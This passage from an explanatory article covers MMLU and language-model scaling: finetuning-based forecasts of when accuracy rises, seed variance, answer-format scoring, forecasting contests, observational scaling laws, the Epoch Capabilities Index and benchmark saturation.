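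Practice questions could also teach some facts. But the full set has only about 30 million tokens, a ten-thousandth of the 300 billion on which the Pythia models trained. That is probably too little text to teach 57 subjects, so the questions more likely taught the models to use knowledge they already had.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, turned the same effect into a forecast. They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an openly released family, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. With ordinary few-shot prompts, none of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints beat chance on MMLU, while both larger models did by the end of training. The team finetuned the small checkpoints on different amounts of MMLU material (test questions for training and the separate validation questions for scoring, since MMLU has no proper training set) and modelled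 the results as

accuracy = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

Here *L* is the pretraining loss, *B* is the floor, *A* is the slope of the climb and *E* is the loss at which the climb starts. With more finetuning data, *E* rises, so weaker models get off the floor. Snell and colleagues described that shift by

*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*

where *D* is the number of finetuning examples and *k*, α and *C* are fitted constants. Setting *D* to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt then gives the loss at which a model with no finetuning should leave chance. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, which had played no part in the fit, served as the check.

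For MMLU, the forecast fell within 0.1 nats of the loss at which accuracy actually began to rise (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). The forecast succeeded only when the best checkpoint in the fit had used at least about 10²² FLOP. The first checkpoint to beat chance had used about 5 × 10²² FLOP, so the method could predict the rise across a 4.3-fold increase in compute. It also correctly predicted that a second OpenLLaMA series, trained on different text, would beat chance earlier than the first.

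This partly meets Jason Wei's challenge to the critics to predict a sharp rise from smaller models. But the method forecasts where the rise starts and was not designed to predict how high it goes. Its tolerance of 0.1 nats can also cover a wide range of model sizes. In the same paper, Snell and colleagues estimate that Llama 2, at 70 billion parameters, is 0.15 nats short of the point where performance starts to rise on a hard programming benchmark, and that closing this gap would take a model of about 325 billion parameters. Loss falls more slowly with size in models that large, so 0.1 nats covers a narrower range for the smaller OpenLLaMA models, though perhaps not a very narrow one.

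Snell and colleagues leave open why finetuning moves the bend. It might speed up a change that pretraining would have brought about later, or it might bring out an ability the model already has. They too found that MMLU performance still jumps when measured with a continuous, probability-based metric.

### Eighty copies of one model

All of these curves come from one training run per model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that using a single run per size can by itself produce a jump, if each run tends either to acquire an ability or to miss it depending on its random seed.

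Suppose that successful training runs score 60% and failed ones 25%, and that the chance of success is 10% for a small model, 40% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. Averaged over many runs, accuracy would rise steadily with size, from 28.5% to 39% to 53%. A laboratory that trained each size once would most likely see 25%, 25% and 60%, and would report a sudden ability in the largest model. By chance, it might instead see the jump at the medium model.

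Zhao and colleagues first showed this pattern in models that learn to add long numbers and are small enough to train from 200 random starts at each size. As the models grew, the most common result jumped while the average rose more evenly. There was also an abrupt change at a minimum depth or width, below which no run succeeded, but this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

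Pretraining a language model 80 times would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an existing model with half a billion parameters. In each copy, they replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU training questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to 0%. At 10%, the copies split into one group near 0% and another at 25% or above. Beyond 20%, all of them scored around chance or better.

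The split at 10% also appeared in the loss, a continuous measure, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). The distribution of the copies' ordinary training losses had one smooth peak, so the clusters did not arise only because some runs had gone badly overall.

It is doubtful how far this carries over to real pretraining, because all 80 copies share the lower layers of one pretrained model and whatever knowledge those layers hold. The experiment therefore measures the role of luck in relearning how to give an answer, and gives little evidence about its role in acquiring the knowledge. The scores near 0% fit this reading, because they come from models that fail to produce a valid answer. The usual MMLU scoring compares only the four letters, so these models would get about 25% and much of the gap between the groups would close.

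Zhao and colleagues also report that all copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the 10% mixture scored at or above chance. They attribute this to size, but the larger copies were trained for five passes over the data and the smaller ones for two.

The checkpoint studies are some evidence against a large role for luck. The three models that Du and colleagues trained rose above chance accuracy at similar losses, which would be unlikely if random initialization largely determined when a model learns to do MMLU. The OpenLLaMA models of different sizes also performed similarly at equal loss. However, six runs are too few to rule out that another run would have improved later.

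### Subject knowledge and the answer format

To score on MMLU, a model has to know something about the subject and match that knowledge to a letter. Changing the answer format is one way to separate these two abilities. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a testing standard proposed by the Allen Institute for AI, distinguishes letter scoring from full-answer scoring. In full-answer scoring, the prompt contains the question without the list of options. The tester inserts each answer in turn, records the probability the model gives its text, and picks the most probable answer, usually after correcting for length.

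Full-answer scoring is closer to what models do in pretraining. Gu and colleagues developed the standard on 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Smaller base models need the full-answer format to show what they can do, while stronger ones can answer by letter, so the standard uses the better of each model's scores in the two formats.

The choice between scoring full answers and scoring letters can greatly change how two models compare. On ARC Challenge, a public leaderboard that scored full answers put Llama 2 13B at 59.4% and Llama 3 8B at 60.2%, a gap of 0.8 points. Gu and colleagues scored letters and measured 67.3% and 79.3%, a gap of 12 points, though the prompts also differed in other ways.

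Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues provide the best comparison for MMLU itself. When they rescored their models by full answers, the advantage of the newer ones fell from 6.8 points to 0.8, and accuracy rose more smoothly with compute. They also made the reverse change to ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, on which old and new models had been level. Rewriting these tests as questions with lettered options produced gaps of 12 and 11 points. Leaked test questions would not explain these gaps, because the questions were the same in both formats.

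A model that has not learned to use the answer letters may give the correct one about a quarter of the probability no matter how much it knows. Its Brier score, like its accuracy, will then be close to that of guessing. The bend still appears under continuous metrics such as this, which is good evidence that right-or-wrong grading does not create it, but weak evidence that models gain the knowledge at that point.

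Du and colleagues considered the format but preferred to explain the bend by the difficulty of the questions. Their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading exam with similar multiple-choice prompts, so the format did not stop them there. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems with free-form answers, accuracy stayed flat until the same loss as on MMLU, about 2.2, and answer letters cannot be the reason for that. However, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practice moved the bend on GSM8K as well, which suggests that unfamiliarity with a task can hold a model back even when there are no letters to choose. RACE is also a special case, since the passage supplies the information and the model only has to find it. The two explanations are compatible, because small models may have little knowledge to use on hard questions and also fail to show some of it when the format is unfamiliar.

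Full-answer scoring also has faults. It cannot handle an option such as "none of the above", and the result depends on the correction for length. On MMLU, one correction worked best for seven of the 15 models and another for the other eight, though the difference was small. Full-answer scoring also understates the accuracy of strong models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on a later model family, uses only letter scoring for MMLU because all the models it compares do much better that way.

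Researchers also cannot assume that a model stores each fact once and can use it in any format. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested 230 simple facts, such as the capitals of countries, in six formats at 105 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. If the model drew on a single store, a fact it could produce in one format should have appeared in any other format it had begun to master. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that could test this, the fact did not appear when expected. Facts that the model first learned to write out usually carried over to the other formats, but those it first learned to pick from options often did not. A correct multiple-choice answer is therefore poor evidence that a model could have given the answer without seeing the options.

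## Statistical fits across many models, and MMLU in forecasting

People have tried to predict the MMLU scores of future models from those of current ones, both by judgement and by fitting curves to dozens of public models at once. Such forecasts don't require knowing why MMLU accuracy rises above chance where it does. The later fits use MMLU as one of the input scores rather than as the score to predict.

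### Human forecasts of MMLU scores

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate predictions. The 73 forecasters gave full probability distributions for future MMLU scores. Chinchilla passed their prediction for June 2023 more than a year early, and its score lay in the far right tail of their distribution for June 2022.

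Steinhardt then registered a personal forecast for June 2023, which *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares with the forecasts of other groups. The best score by that date was 86.4%, from OpenAI's GPT-4. Steinhardt's median had been about 82%, and the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did worst, with a median of 72.5% a month before their new round closed, and the actual score again fell far outside their distribution.

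Steinhardt had objected at the time that 72.5% was too low even for models that already existed. Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematics, did much better than Chinchilla on the STEM questions, and a model with the strengths of both would have scored about 74.2%. To that figure Steinhardt added about five points for known improvements, or eleven based on the past trend, and chose a forecast between the two results.

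In a separate tournament, AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records on other topics) forecast the best MMLU score in 2024. Before the outcome was known, Steinhardt graded their forecasts against a newer one from Metaculus, which gave a 50% chance that the score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'.

Most of these groups guessed too low, though two yearly results on one exam are a small sample. Each forecast also required guessing both what the laboratories would build and how well it would score.

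### Curves from compute to score

David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Epoch AI, 2023) addresses only the second guess. Owen collected results for 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of training compute, and predicted scores in two steps.

Owen first used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its parameters and training tokens. Owen expressed that loss as "scaled compute", the least compute that could reach it with the best balance of model size and data. Gopher was too large for the amount of text it processed, so its scaled compute is lower than the compute DeepMind used to train it. Owen then fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to predict the benchmark score from scaled compute.

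To test the curves, Owen held out the models with the most scaled compute, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the held-out scores. On averages over many tasks, such as MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks), the mean error was 6 percentage points when predicting across one order of magnitude of compute. Hypermind's forecasters had missed by about 10 and 14 points, but they had to guess what the next model would be, while Owen's predictions use the model's known size and training data. Six points is most of the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, so the method can roughly estimate a model's score but can't rank two close competitors.

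The fit needs some models that already score well above chance. Suppose that *x* is the base-10 logarithm of compute and that accuracy follows

accuracy = 25 + 75 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*x* − *m*)))

where *k* sets the steepness and *m* the midpoint. Here are two such curves, one with *k* = 2 and *m* = 24, the other with *k* = 1.2 and *m* = 25.3.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Steep curve | Shallow curve |
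|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| 10²² | 26.3% | 26.4% |
| 10²³ | 33.9% | 29.5% |
| 10²⁴ | 62.5% | 38.0% |

At the two lower levels of compute, the curves differ by less than MMLU's sampling error of about 0.4 points, so fitting those scores could not show which curve is right. The gap grows to four points at 10²³ FLOP and more than 24 points at 10²⁴. Four points is easy to measure on 14,000 questions, so testing a single model at 10²³ FLOP would largely determine which curve is right.

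Scores on individual tasks were harder to predict than averages across tasks. Owen's back-tests for Epoch AI came within 10 points on more than half of the individual BIG-Bench tasks, but the errors were much larger on a minority, particularly tasks scored by multiple choice. That fits the later finding that a multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. MMLU is also multiple-choice, but errors on its subjects partly cancel in the average.

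Scaled compute adjusts for a poor balance between model size and data, but not for better data or training methods. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) plots scores on GPQA Diamond, a harder science exam, against compute. Most models below 10²⁴ FLOP scored close to chance, and some scored below it because they could not parse the question format. Above that level, accuracy rose about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At equal compute, newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than older ones, so a curve based on compute alone will tend to underestimate models with newer training recipes.

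### MMLU as an input

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, got around this problem by putting measured ability on the horizontal axis in place of compute. They supposed that a few underlying capabilities determine a model's score on every benchmark, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities. In a slightly simplified notation, their model has three equations:

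*S* ≈ θ log *C* + ν

*B* ≈ γ · *S*

log(*Y* / (1 − *Y*)) ≈ β · *S* + α

*S* is a short list of numbers representing the model's capabilities, and *C* is its training compute. *B* is its score on a standard benchmark such as MMLU, and *Y* is its accuracy on the task to predict, as a fraction between 0 and 1. The third equation is a sigmoid written as a straight line. Only θ and ν vary between families. With a single capability and base-10 logarithms, two families with θ = 1 whose ν differ by 0.5 would have parallel lines of capability against log compute, and the family with the higher ν would need about a third of the compute to reach any given capability level.

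The researchers estimated *S* from the scores of 77 base models in 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, the maths problems of GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three components covered about 97% of the variance, and the first alone covered nearly 80%. The first is roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second gives more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming. Within a family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9).

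Ruan and colleagues then fitted the third equation to weaker models, by default the 47 with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP), and tested it on the 30 stronger ones. The tasks they tested included four from BIG-Bench that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. On all four, accuracy followed a smooth sigmoid, and the capability measures predicted the stronger models' accuracy much better than training compute did. In May 2024, the team published its fitted formulas and committed to checking them against future models. By September it had 20 new models to check, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions held up well.

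In this test, MMLU helped to locate each model on the horizontal axis and was not one of the emergent tasks. The result therefore doesn't show that anyone could have predicted MMLU's own rise from models that scored near 25%. The method has an advantage on tasks like word unscrambling because a model that fails the task may still have informative scores on easier benchmarks.

The "weaker" models were also not always weak at the target task. On the two arithmetic tasks, so many of the 47 models were already near perfect that the researchers cut the compute limit to a quarter of its original value. They also removed GSM8K from the inputs. A compute limit still includes recent, efficient models, and a sigmoid is much easier to fit when even a few of them score on the slope of the curve. Separating models by compute is therefore an easier test than holding out every model that can do the task.

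Placing a model from a new family also requires its benchmark scores, so somebody must have built and tested it first. The method can spare researchers an expensive evaluation, but on its own it doesn't predict what next year's models will score.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested both uses on 38 models and six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They fitted curves to earlier models and used them to predict later ones. The typical error was 6.8 points when they predicted from the later models' known first component, calculated without the benchmark being predicted, compared with 10.2 points from scaled compute and 14.6 from release date.

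They also tried to forecast the best models' scores from scratch. Predicting scores directly from release date gave a typical error of 12.5 points. Using the date to predict the first component, and that component to predict the score, reduced the error to 8.2. But an intermediate step did not always help. Using compute to predict Elo ratings, which come from users' votes between pairs of answers, and then using those ratings to predict scores gave an error of 19.7 points, compared with 11.9 for compute alone. These last figures are noisy because they cover only the few models that led at the time. Averages over six benchmarks can also hide large errors on one of them.

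### What correlations across public models leave out

None of these fits shows that raising a model's MMLU score would raise its score on anything else. Larger models tend to do better on most tests, and so do models from laboratories with better data. Either pattern would make MMLU a good predictor of arithmetic scores even if the knowledge it tests had no effect on arithmetic.

The clearest case where the prediction should fail is a model that has practiced multiple-choice questions. The practice would raise the model's MMLU score and therefore its estimated capability. The third equation would then predict better subtraction, even though the practice had not taught the model to subtract.

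Ruan and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their fitted weights than their data support. MMLU and HumanEval carry more weight in predicting GSM8K scores when models write out their reasoning. From this they infer that scaling models in a way that improves general knowledge and coding will lead to larger gains from written reasoning. That may be true, but testing it would require training otherwise identical models on different amounts of general-knowledge and code data. The 77 models are also not independent, because models in the same family share data and methods.

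### One score among many in a capabilities index

With more benchmarks, the same idea can produce a common scale for models that never took the same test. In 2025, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind built one from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model each score as

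score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

Here *C* is the model's capability (not its compute), and *D* and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose MMLU has difficulty 0, both it and a second, harder exam have slope 1, and scores are rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. A model that scores 50% on MMLU has capability 0. If it scores 27% on the second exam, that exam's difficulty must be 1. Another model that has taken only the second exam and scored 73% then has capability 2, and the formula predicts that it would score 88% on MMLU, or 91% before rescaling. The real fit estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, so a single odd score has less influence.

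The formula doesn't include compute, so Ho and colleagues could compare the resulting capabilities with compute afterwards. In three Llama families, capability rose with the logarithm of compute, by about 0.39 units on average for each tenfold increase. For comparison, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 1.05 units. Among leading models, better methods added about 0.3 units a year at fixed compute, equivalent to a sixfold yearly drop in the compute needed for the same capability. But they found that this factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50, depending mainly on which family they used to estimate the effect of compute.

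They also concede that one number can't describe a model fully. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that uses images. To look for gaming of benchmarks, they compared capability estimates from benchmarks that major laboratories report with estimates from benchmarks that the laboratories don't report. The reported benchmarks gave slightly higher estimates, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, so it provides no evidence about MMLU.

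Epoch AI maintains a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. MMLU is one of 14 benchmarks for which the index relies on scores that developers report about their own models. Developers may pick flattering results, so Epoch AI also uses its own tests and independent leaderboards. Epoch AI included the older benchmarks to widen the range of difficulty, which makes the estimates more precise. The index leaves out models from before 2023, including Gopher, Chinchilla and the original PaLM, because data on them are sparse.

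Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales every benchmark on which guessing earns marks, so that the score expected from guessing becomes zero. For benchmarks with a known rate of faulty questions, it also sets the top of the scale to the highest score a model could properly reach, rather than 100%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which keeps the sigmoid formula but estimates a range of plausible values for each model. This version sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places other models relative to those two.

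### Why MMLU no longer separates the leading models

The best published MMLU scores have risen little since GPT-4. There's AI For That's *MMLU*, which lists 22 models, ranks GPT-4.1 (2025) first at 90.2%, only 3.8 points above GPT-4's score two years earlier. The best score had risen 42.5 points between GPT-3 and GPT-4, in less than three years. Models kept improving in general after 2023. Ho and colleagues estimate that leading models gained about 0.55 capability units a year, so two years' progress roughly equals the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

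Part of the slowdown follows from the shape of the curve. With a slope of 1, one extra unit of capability raises a model's MMLU score from 62.5% to about 80%, but from 90.2% to only about 96%. Sampling error at this level is only about a quarter of a point, so a one-point gap between two leading models can be statistically significant. But differences in prompts and testing can shift scores by just as much, and developers don't all test the same way.

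Faulty questions lower the ceiling further. If the official answer were wrong on 5% of the questions, a model that knew every true answer would score about 95%, and a model at 90% would have half the headroom it seemed to have. A score above 95% would be a warning sign, because the model would have to match some of the wrong answers in the key, either by luck or because it had seen the key in training. How much the index should rescale MMLU therefore depends on MMLU's error rate. Epoch AI's adjustment can be large, since it found errors in 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of an early version of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

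MMLU-Pro now has the same problem. On September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's archived leaderboard, *MMLU Pro* (2026), with 92.38%, and the top seven models were within 2.3 points of one another. Some forecasting has moved to other tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results on newer benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, but the forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low.

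A ceiling also affects forecasts that use MMLU as an input. Pimpale and colleagues point out that the first component stops rising once all its benchmarks are saturated, and then can't distinguish a new leading model from the last one. The index avoids this by adding harder tests. On the index, GPT-4 held the lead for about a year after its release, longer than any later model.

Many small and older models, however, still fall on the steep part of MMLU's curve. Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if at least four of its rescaled scores lie between 10% and 90%. If the rescaling corrects only for guessing, that range corresponds to MMLU scores between 32.5% and 92.5%. The longer-trained PaLM 62B (62.8%) and the largest original LLaMA (63.4%) both fall within it, though they would score close to zero on FrontierMath.
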